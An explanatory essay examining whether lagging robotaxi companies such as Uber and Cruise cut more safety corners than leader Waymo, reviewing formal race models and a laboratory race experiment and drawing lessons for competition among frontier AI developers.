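# Whether trailing companies took more safety risks in the robotaxi race, and what that says about races in frontier AI

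## The race for driverless taxis and the claim about who takes risks

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated system, with or without a human on board to supervise it. Companies in the United States have tried to build robotaxi businesses since Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and several of the best-funded have given up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. General Motors shut down its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxi service after a Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, expanded more slowly than Uber or General Motors had planned to, and now runs the largest robotaxi service in the country.

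Many people explain this history by which companies were ahead and which were behind. They argue that a company that is behind has less to lose and more to gain from a gamble, so it will accept risks that the leader would turn down. If they are right, this matters well beyond taxis, because the same reasoning appears in warnings about companies racing to build the most capable AI models.

Some invented numbers show why the claim is plausible. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of ending up with the market and a laggard has a 10% chance. Either can skip a precaution, which saves enough time to add five percentage points to its chance but brings a 10% risk of a disaster that ends its whole programme. Skipping the precaution lowers the leader's overall chance to 76.5% (90% of 85%) but raises the laggard's to 13.5% (90% of 15%). Only the laggard benefits, because it has a much smaller chance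 of winning to lose in a disaster.

But this result depends on how far behind the laggard is. If it is so far back that the time saved adds only one point, skipping the precaution lowers its chance to 9.9%, so it should keep the precaution too. On those numbers, a trailing company should take the gamble only if doing so gives it a real chance of catching up. Formal models of races treat this trade-off more carefully. Neither company's calculation includes the risk to the pedestrian.

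A version of the claim was circulating in the industry by 2024. *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024) quotes Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner, who thought other companies might move too fast because they had to justify themselves to investors. Waymo, with Google's cash behind it, had "the comfort to take a somewhat cautious pace of growth." Pacheco's reason is money rather than position in the race. By that reasoning, a leader running out of cash would be more likely to rush than a well-funded company behind it.

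### How a robotaxi works

A robotaxi carries cameras and usually radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Software combines the readings into a picture of the road, predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path. The hardware differs a good deal between companies. The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race* counts 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars on Waymo's latest vehicles, while Tesla relies on eight cameras alone. During testing, a safety driver sits in the car, ready to take over if the system fails. A disengagement occurs whenever the system hands over to the safety driver or the safety driver overrides it. Once a company trusts the system enough, it removes the safety driver, and the car is then in driverless operation. The industry calls such a car Level 4, meaning that it can drive without human supervision inside an approved area.

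Even then, Waymo employs staff to help cars remotely when they get into difficulty. Using state regulatory data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times for every hundred rides.

Each of these layers of protection takes time or money, and a company cuts a safety corner when it removes, weakens or skips a known precaution to save either. Removing the safety driver does not count by itself, because a driverless taxi is the product all the companies are trying to build. It counts if the company skips testing that it knew should come first.

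### Who was ahead, and when

Google had a six-year start on Uber, which entered in 2015 by recruiting robotics specialists from Carnegie Mellon University. In August 2016, Uber also bought Otto, a self-driving truck startup staffed by former Google engineers. Bloomberg's *Who's Winning the Self-Driving Car Race?* (2018) describes the purchase as an attempt to "catapult Uber to the front". The purchase led to a trade-secrets lawsuit from Google's parent company, Alphabet. General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco startup, in 2016 as well. By the end of May 2018, Bloomberg ranked Waymo first and GM second, and expected Waymo to launch a public driverless service at least a year before its nearest rivals.

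Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at first only late at night and in part of the city. Waymo got permission to do the same there only in August 2023, so Cruise, usually remembered as the laggard, was ahead for fourteen months in the city where the two competed most directly. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide after the October 2023 crash. By May 2024 Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

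Tesla's service started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a human monitor in each. In April 2026, Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* still called Waymo "the clear robotaxi leader" and noted that Tesla had only recently put a handful of fully driverless cars on the road. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's total miles without a monitor in the car rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September.

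Waymo has been growing fast as well. The company reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). By 17 November it was reporting "over half a million", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, and Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 cities in October. Waymo also plans to keep expanding quickly. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) gives the target for rides in its title, and DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports a goal of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from 4,000 in October.

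Outside investors and lenders are paying for much of this. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, while the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Waymo, the leader, has had trouble with regulators too. In November California banned its cars from the state's freeways after they drove into construction zones, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the United States, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

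All of this concerns the American race. China has a robotaxi industry of its own, and a worldwide ranking would have to include it.

### The ranking depends on the measure

In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the competition with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was responding to a chart of driverless miles in Austin, where Tesla had edged ahead. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the chart compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. The national version of the chart showed Waymo with about seven times as many driverless miles as Tesla.

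| Measure | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles a week, Austin | 406,000 (average, April–June 2026) | 438,000 (week ending 18 October 2026) |
| Driverless miles a week, all markets | 3.9 million (average, April–June 2026) | 558,000 (best week as of late October 2026) |
| Total miles | 271.3 million with no human driver (2020 to June 2026) | 10 million "autonomous" (2 December 2026) |
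| Vehicles | 4,488 (recall filings, November 2026) | more than 1,300 (tracker estimate, December 2026) |

Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether Tesla's 10 million miles include those driven with a supervisor in the car, so the figure can't be assumed to measure the same thing as Waymo's 271.3 million. Tesla had about one million unsupervised miles in early September, and its best week up to mid-October was 558,000. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles by 2 December, it would have needed something like 840,000 a week from mid-October onwards, about 50% more than in that best week. A fleet growing as quickly as Tesla's might manage that.

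Driverless miles are probably the best single measure of a company's position in the race, since they show how much it trusts its system on public roads. But they include miles driven without a rider, which Hubbard found made up 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026.

Paid rides are closer to the business the companies are competing for, but they also depend on fares and demand, and a company can choose when to announce its ride figures. Waymo's headline figure stayed at about half a million paid rides a week from March to November 2026, while its weekly driverless miles rose from roughly 3.9 million to 6 million. In California, Waymo's miles rose 18% between the second and third quarters while its rides fell 3%.

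Counting cities gives a small service the same weight as a large one. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown in which Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and only dozens in Denver.

Disengagements were the usual measure before driverless operation began, because California requires companies testing there to disclose them. Waymo had by far the lowest rate in the state when Bloomberg drew up its 2018 ranking, and Uber's figures before the Tempe death were poor. But a company can lower its rate by testing on emptier streets, or by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they grab the wheel, which would itself be taking a safety risk. The measure is also meaningless once there is no safety driver to intervene.

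Bloomberg's ranking also relied on the companies' own announcements. GM placed second partly because it planned to launch a ride-hailing service in late 2019, but Cruise didn't start its paid driverless service until 2022.

### What a fair test needs

Two trailing companies failed and the leader survived, which fits the claim that trailing companies take more safety risks but also fits several other explanations, including luck. A case counts as evidence only if it meets three conditions: the company's place in the race was established before the incident, a specific decision, not just a crash, shows that the company cut a corner on safety, and something shows that rivalry caused that decision.

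A company's position in the race has to be judged on evidence from before the incident, because companies that have serious crashes lose permits, staff and months of testing, and so fall in the ranking. Bloomberg's 2018 list, for example, appeared ten weeks after the Tempe death. It put Uber among the "Unusual Cases and Dark Horses" and mentioned the fatal collision in the same passage, so it is not evidence that Uber was behind when the company made the decisions that led to the collision. The measure of position also has to be chosen in advance. Before October 2023, Waymo had the older public driverless service and Cruise had the longer record of paid driverless rides in San Francisco, so an analyst who chose the measure afterwards could put either company in front.

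Crash counts are also a poor measure of whether a company cut corners on safety, because they depend so much on chance and on where the cars drive. In California in 2017, GM's cars had 22 collisions in 132,000 miles, and Waymo's had three in more than 350,000. GM's collision rate per mile was roughly twenty times Waymo's. Yet most of GM's collisions were minor and not the fault of its cars, and GM's president, Dan Ammann, attributed the difference to San Francisco's busy streets. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation is reasonable.

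Deaths are even harder to interpret. In the United States, human drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven about 5 million miles by May 2018, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 94% chance of getting that far without a death. Waymo's clean record was therefore almost no evidence of how cautious it was. A death within a few million miles is stronger evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't show which decision was at fault or whether anybody knew better at the time. Establishing that takes records showing that the company knew about a precaution and chose to drop it, with some sign of what it saved by doing so.

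Evidence about rivalry is the hardest to get. The best evidence would be a document or testimony from the time that ties the decision to a competitor, such as one showing that managers chose a launch date to beat a rival's. A change in a company's conduct soon after it moved ahead or fell behind would be weaker evidence, though still useful. Without either, the decision could just as well have come from impatient investors, as Pacheco suggested, or from management that would have been bad whatever the company's position in the race.

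Some other companies that trailed are not remembered for a crash. In 2018 Hyundai was well behind and did not expect to have a self-driving car ready for market until 2025. Jinwoo Lee, who ran its safety technology centre, told Bloomberg, "We take very conservative steps." Toyota also urged patience. Apple spent years on a car project and closed it in February 2024, having never tested on public roads without a safety driver. These are imperfect counterexamples, because executives' statements may not reflect what their companies do, and carmakers with millions of ordinary cars to sell may never have staked much on winning this race. But all three companies were behind, and on the simplest version of the claim they should have been taking more safety risks.

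## What race models predict for leaders and laggards

Hyundai, Toyota and Apple count against only the simplest version of the claim, that whoever is behind always takes more risk. Race models are mathematical models in which competitors trade safety against the chance of finishing first, and few of them predict this. Their predictions usually depend on how far behind the laggard is and how much it minds losing. In the best-known model, the leader takes dangerous risks when the race is close.

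### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

That model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for a race to build AI but thought it could apply to other technology races, especially those that give the winner a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

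A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how bad a rival's win is for the team. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, one point is half the range, so a weak team can overtake a much stronger one. If they range from 0 to 20, one point makes little difference, so teams have little reason to skimp on safety.

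Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Their results depend on what the teams know about each other.

### Teams that know only their own capability

Suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It considers cutting its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

The safety cut hurts the team if it would have won anyway, because winning is now slightly riskier. The team would have won anyway if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected loss is ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

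The cut helps if some rival was just ahead, which has probability ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/[(1 − s′)µⁿ⁻¹], where s′ is the rate at which a team's safety level rises with its capability. A rival that close has almost the same capability and therefore almost the same safety level. Overtaking that rival raises the team's payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss must balance. After the common terms cancel, that leaves se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), and the solution is a straight line:

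s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions, and more rivals or more enmity make every team less careful.

For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formula becomes s = x/2, so a team at 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. Neither can do better if its rival follows the formula. The rival's score is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a team with score x − s wins with probability x − s. Only a safe win has any value when e = 1, so the expected payoff is s(x − s), which is highest when s is half of x. The team at 1.6 gets an expected payoff of 0.64, compared with 0.60 if it took complete precautions. The team at 0.4 gets 0.04, but it would have no chance of winning if it raised its safety level to 0.4.

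This result is the closest the model comes to the popular claim that laggards take more safety risks. The team at 0.4 can't see its rival's capability, but it can calculate that it has an 80% chance of being behind, and it takes more risk because it has little to lose. With five teams instead of two, teams with the same capabilities would choose safety levels of only 0.32 and 0.08.

The weak team's risk-taking does no harm, though, because the team at 1.6 still has the higher score and wins. The chance of disaster is then 20%, set by the winner's own choice. In this version, the most capable team always wins, and disaster becomes likely only when every team is weak.

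### Teams that can see the gap

Now let every team see every other team's capability. Only the top two matter, and the capability gap between them, Δ, decides what happens.

If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

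In the earlier example, the leader is at 1.6 and e = 1. If its rival is at 0.4, the gap is 1.2, so the leader takes complete precautions. Its score is then 0.6, which the rival couldn't reach even by abandoning safety. If the rival is at 1.5, the gap is 0.1, so the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and it wins the race with a 90% chance of disaster. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.2, the rival could have overtaken it by dropping nearly all its own precautions.

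The leader has the same technology in both cases, and only its rival differs. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level in the close race to 0.2, which is still very low.

More information can therefore make a race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the overall chance of disaster is five in twelve when both teams' capabilities are public and one in three when each team knows only its own. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take complete precautions and the risk is zero. But Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

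Robotaxi companies are somewhere between these cases. They can see each other's published figures, but not how well a rival's unreleased software drives.

### Luck, beliefs and harm by the losers

In this model only the winner's safety level matters, because a losing team never finishes its technology and so never hurts anyone. On public roads a company can hurt someone whatever its place in the race, as Uber did when its car killed a pedestrian during testing. The weak team that lost in the model with a safety level of 0.2 would be the more dangerous of the two on a street.

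*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two states, where the loser's safety level also affects the outcome. If it counts as much as the winner's, with full enmity and private information, the formula gives safety levels of x/3 instead of x/2 in the two-team example. Safety falls from 0.8 to 0.53 for the team at 1.6 and from 0.2 to 0.13 for the team at 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 67%.

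Both teams become less careful because each now controls only part of the risk. A precaution slows a team as much as before but gives less protection. The weakest team is still the least careful in this example because enmity is high. When enmity is lower, weak teams take more care, since they expect to lose and can now make the rival's victory safer. Moderately strong teams then take the most risk.

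In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also assumes that a catastrophe can start at any competitor. The AI companies in the baseline model are identical, so none leads or lags, but each still goes too fast because it counts only its own share of the danger it adds.

The original model also leaves out luck, so the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a measure of how decisive the race is. At a decisiveness of 0 the winner is random, and at very high values their model matches the original. In between, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and a 73% chance when it is 10. Cutting corners helps a team less when luck matters more, so teams generally do less of it. Luck also changes the effect of information. In their main example, public information is the more dangerous kind only when decisiveness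 is above about 6.

They also distinguish being behind from knowing it. A laggard that can see a large gap has reason to stop competing. One that only suspects it is weak may take large risks, because its rivals might be weak too. Their example is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. It sped up because it wrongly thought it was behind, but the episode is weaker evidence about safety, because the account doesn't identify a precaution that the Americans dropped.

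For robotaxis, this means a company's own view of its position matters more than outsiders' ranking of it. A company in second place may behave like a desperate laggard if its managers think the leader is about to launch.

### Why a distant laggard may give up

In most economic models of patent races, companies choose how much to spend on research, and falling behind discourages them. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that the leader does more research in a two-stage race, and that both companies work harder if the laggard catches up.

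Research costs money whether or not it leads to a patent. A company with a 40% chance of a $10 billion prize can expect to win $4 billion on average, which justifies a large budget. A company with a 2% chance can expect only $200 million and may do better to close the programme.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by the economist Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues, shows that even a tiny head start can drive everyone else out of a race when a laggard has no way to jump past the leader. If leapfrogging is possible, the laggard has a reason to stay. Uber's purchase of Otto looks like an attempt to leapfrog.

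These models don't show whether a discouraged company is dangerous. A company that leaves the race no longer poses a risk, but one that stays on a smaller budget might cut spending on testing and safety drivers. The models don't include a safety level, so they can't be used to distinguish a company that spends less on research from one that spends less on precautions.

### Long shots

Other models support the idea that a laggard has nothing to lose. In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) lets companies choose between a technology with predictable results and one with variable results. Under some conditions, the leader picks the predictable technology and the laggard picks the variable one.

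Suppose a laggard is five points behind with one round left. A predictable approach always adds ten points, and a variable one adds zero or twenty with equal probability, so both average ten. If the leader takes the predictable approach, the laggard is certain to lose by doing the same but has a 50% chance of winning with the variable one.

Cabral and Anderson's *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance* studies a similar contest between two players who choose how much risk to take at every moment and earn more the further ahead they are. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. When the two are close, both may take risks.

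A company that is far behind gambles in these models but cuts its effort in the patent races. The two results are compatible because extra effort costs money, while the variable technology costs no more than the predictable one, so even a company with poor prospects might as well try it. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds both patterns in a single model: the leader invests more, and the laggard is more likely to choose the riskier path.

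Risk in these models means the chance that a project fails, not the chance that somebody gets hurt. A robotaxi company that bets on an unproven type of sensor might still test it carefully, while one that uses well-understood technology might skip the testing. Only the second company is taking a safety risk. Cabral's result therefore supports the claim about robotaxis only where the option more likely to fail is also the more dangerous one.

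Laboratory tests of race models have had mixed results. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment based on Harris and Vickers' model, found "only limited support" for the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind did lead to unsafe development.

### When a laggard gambles with safety

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models discouragement and safety together. Two states race to deploy a dangerous technology, and each learns more about it over time. In every round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives the state the best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both states get −1 if there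 is a disaster.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose the laggard is certain to lose the race if it waits. Losing the race is a loss of e, on a scale where a disaster is a loss of 1. The laggard can instead make one attempt to deploy early, which causes a disaster with probability d and ends the race, by victory or disaster, with probability q. The expected loss from trying is d + (1 − q)e, which is less than e whenever qe is greater than d.

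If q is 50% and e is 0.3, the gamble is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is below 15%. If the laggard's technology is so far behind that q is only 20%, that limit falls to 6%. The limit is also low for a laggard that doesn't much mind losing, so the gamble is attractive only to a laggard with both workable technology and a strong dislike of losing.

In the full model, the rivals can move repeatedly and the laggard may catch up. In one set of calculations by Stafford and colleagues, with the same values of q and e, both sides deploy their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster is below about 17%. Above that level, the laggard can hold back in equilibrium.

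They compare the three positions to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck won't cheat if they are likely enough to be caught, and runners who are far behind give up. Those in between know they could still win, but only by taking a shortcut.

The carmakers that trailed in 2018 fit this account reasonably well. Hyundai and Toyota had their ordinary car business to fall back on, so in the model's terms their enmity was low and they had little reason to take safety risks. The fit would be stronger evidence if someone had measured enmity beforehand, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a cautious company didn't care much about winning.

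Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high, a close race can be safer than one with a capable laggard. This reverses the earlier result about a leader at 1.6 and a rival at 1.5. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that catches up can win only by taking fewer precautions than its rival. In Stafford and colleagues' later model, a team catches up by understanding the technology better, so it can get the same performance with less danger. It can also wait, because it now has a fair chance of winning safely later.

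The leader may also take safety risks in this model. If a disaster would harm both sides, a leader facing a reckless laggard may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes one. That motive disappears in an extension where a disaster mainly harms whoever caused it. The extension is closer to robotaxis, where a serious crash does most of its commercial damage to the company responsible. The laggard's behaviour follows the same pattern in both versions.

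### Laggards that race while the leader waits

In the models so far, a competitor that hurries usually takes a risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe a race in which the laggard can hurry without adding danger.

Two firms choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and may become more likely the further that firm goes beyond it.

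In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader may go some distance past the threshold, but then it pauses until either safety research or the laggard catches up. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up, they advance together only as fast as the threshold does. The laggard's racing adds no danger because, in the model, danger depends only on the more capable firm. But a second company testing robotaxis adds danger even if its technology is years behind.

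The leader pauses because it has profits to lose and expects the laggard to stop racing once they are level. If it expects the laggard to race forever, it may keep racing too. In one example, both outcomes are possible with the same lead, depending only on what the leader expects the laggard to do next. If the laggard never slows down, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing.

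Which outcomes can last depends on the effective hazard, the single number Fudenberg and Koh use to summarise the danger of racing. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible and both firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between these thresholds, either can happen. The example falls in this middle range, with thresholds of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9.

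Even under the pacing profile, a leader that is already far beyond the safety threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety research would take too long. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a lead before its rival can respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), the two economists' previous paper, assumed that a firm that stopped could never start again. The newer model fits robotaxi companies better, since they can suspend a service and resume it later.

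In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find cases where the leader pauses and the laggard races, but in their model the laggard's racing could cause a catastrophe. They model two states working towards superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost all economically useful work. Each state either pauses, which makes its technology completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins.

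Whether a state races depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do compared with the value of winning safely. Suppose the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If the states are evenly matched, then under the model's formulas both race whenever the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If one state instead has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it is willing to pause, even while the laggard races, once the harm exceeds about 1.4 times that value. The laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value.

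A wider gap raises the laggard's limit further, towards 4.2, so the most distant laggard is the hardest to stop. This contradicts Stafford and colleagues, whose distant laggard gives up. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues treat a laggard's racing as dangerous only if the laggard wins. Racing can multiply a distant laggard's small chance of winning by more than four, but while that chance is small, so is the expected harm. As the laggard falls further behind, the expected benefit and harm of racing shrink together, so it never reaches a point where stopping is better.

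A robotaxi company's test cars can kill someone even if it has little chance of winning the market. As the company falls behind, its likely reward shrinks but the danger stays the same. It should therefore become more cautious if it bears enough of the losses from a crash, but it may keep taking risks if other people bear nearly all of them.

### The number of rivals

In some models, firms cut corners without any of them being behind. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed when there are more firms in the race. The paper's main results concern the number of firms racing, not which one is ahead.

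The firms in their model may race even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. According to Dziuda, a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by its rivals, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026; an account of the research from the public policy school where two of the three researchers work). This reasoning doesn't apply well to robotaxis, because a company that has left the business loses little when a former competitor has a crash.

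The effect of crowding could still apply to robotaxis, however. If companies took more safety risks in the years before several of them gave up, the number of rivals could explain this as well as a company's position in the race. A fair test would compare the leader and the laggards in the same period.

### Predictions by position

Either careful or reckless behavior by a laggard would fit some race model, so the robotaxi record can't test all the models at once. It can test a particular model, as long as researchers establish how far the company was behind the leader and why it wanted to win before they look at its safety record. The models' predictions differ most for companies far behind the leader.

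| Model | Distant laggard | Close laggard | Leader with a safe lead | Leader under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, private information | Takes few precautions if its own capability is low; can't see the gap | Same rule; can't tell that it is close | Takes more precautions if its own capability is high | Same rule; can't tell that a rival is close |
| Armstrong and colleagues, public information | Can't win, so its safety level has no effect | Takes fewer precautions than the leader, but loses | Takes complete precautions | Drops precautions as the gap closes |
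| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Competes less if it can see the gap; may take large risks if it can't | Cuts safety if it can see how close it is | Takes more precautions | Cuts safety, but less if luck matters a lot |
| Harris and Vickers (effort, not safety) | Makes little effort | Tries harder | Makes more effort than the laggard | Tries hardest |
| Cabral; Cabral and Anderson (variable results, not safety) | Chooses the long shot | May choose the long shot | Chooses the predictable technology | May choose the long shot |
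| Stafford and colleagues | Waits | Gambles if enmity is high; otherwise waits | Waits or deploys a safer version | May deploy a riskier version to finish first |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing profile | Races, without adding danger | Races until level, without adding danger | Pauses, unless safety research is too far behind | Same rule; keeps pace with safety research once level |
| Roussel and colleagues | Races unless a catastrophe would be extremely costly | Races, but a lower cost is enough to stop it | Pauses | Races unless a catastrophe would be costly |

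## What experiments and contests show about falling behind

Laboratory games and professional contests can show more directly than company records whether falling behind makes competitors take more risk, because researchers can see each competitor's position and how much risk that competitor takes next.

### A technology race for £2

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them in a game as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's last choice, progress and risk. They didn't know which round would be the last, because the race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Its expected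 length was nine rounds.

The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned units each round: 1 each if both played Safe, 2 each if both played Unsafe, and, if they chose differently, 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. But only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

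This rule favors laggards. Players who lost the race kept their earnings however often they had played Unsafe, so playing Unsafe put a laggard's earnings at risk only if they went on to win. A leader had much more at stake. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe round adds nearly seven percentage points to the winner's risk of losing about 110 units. The winner therefore loses around 7 units on average for each Unsafe round and gains an extra 1.4.

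Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of lotteries, would affect how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

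They then added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (The caption of one chart in the paper reverses this order.) The groups are hard to compare because 69% of the players in the added group were South African, against 23% in the 60% group. In models that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

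### How much race position mattered

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not committed to in advance. It covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated how the odds of playing Unsafe changed with a player's lead, both players' last moves and the player's first-round choice. The odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe.

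When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead multiplied the odds of Unsafe by about 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. After other combinations of moves, the same model gives different answers:

| Moves in the last round | Effect of one extra step of lead on the odds of Unsafe |
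|---|---|
| Both played Safe | × 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | × 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | × 1.23 |

Players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent therefore tended to take more risks the further ahead they were. The paper reports no separate significance test for this reversed effect, but it differs significantly from the effect in the first row (p = 0.011).

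Even the result in the first row is fragile. If the model leaves out the first-round choice, 0.74 becomes 0.79 and the effect is no longer significant (p = 0.113). A different type of regression, which the researchers registered in advance to test the role of risk appetite, gives 0.75 (p = 0.064). In simpler models that estimate a single effect of position across all situations, a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play, by a factor of 1.07 or 1.11 per step, but neither figure is significant at the 5% level.

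The title is therefore too strong. Falling behind went with more Unsafe play mainly after both players had been careful, and those rounds were a minority, since players chose Unsafe in 58% of all decisions. The effect should also have been easy to find in this game, because a laggard had almost nothing to lose by choosing Unsafe, while a leader had a lot to lose.

Winners played Unsafe more often than losers on average. The rules guarantee this, because both players have the same number of rounds and each Unsafe choice adds half a step. It doesn't contradict the position effect, which concerns what players do next, given the score.

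Suppose one player in a nine-round game plays Unsafe for the first six rounds and then plays Safe. The other plays Safe for four rounds, sees that it is behind, and plays Unsafe for the last five. The first player wins by 12 steps to 11.5 and has made more Unsafe choices, six to five, but only the trailing player was playing Unsafe in the last three rounds.

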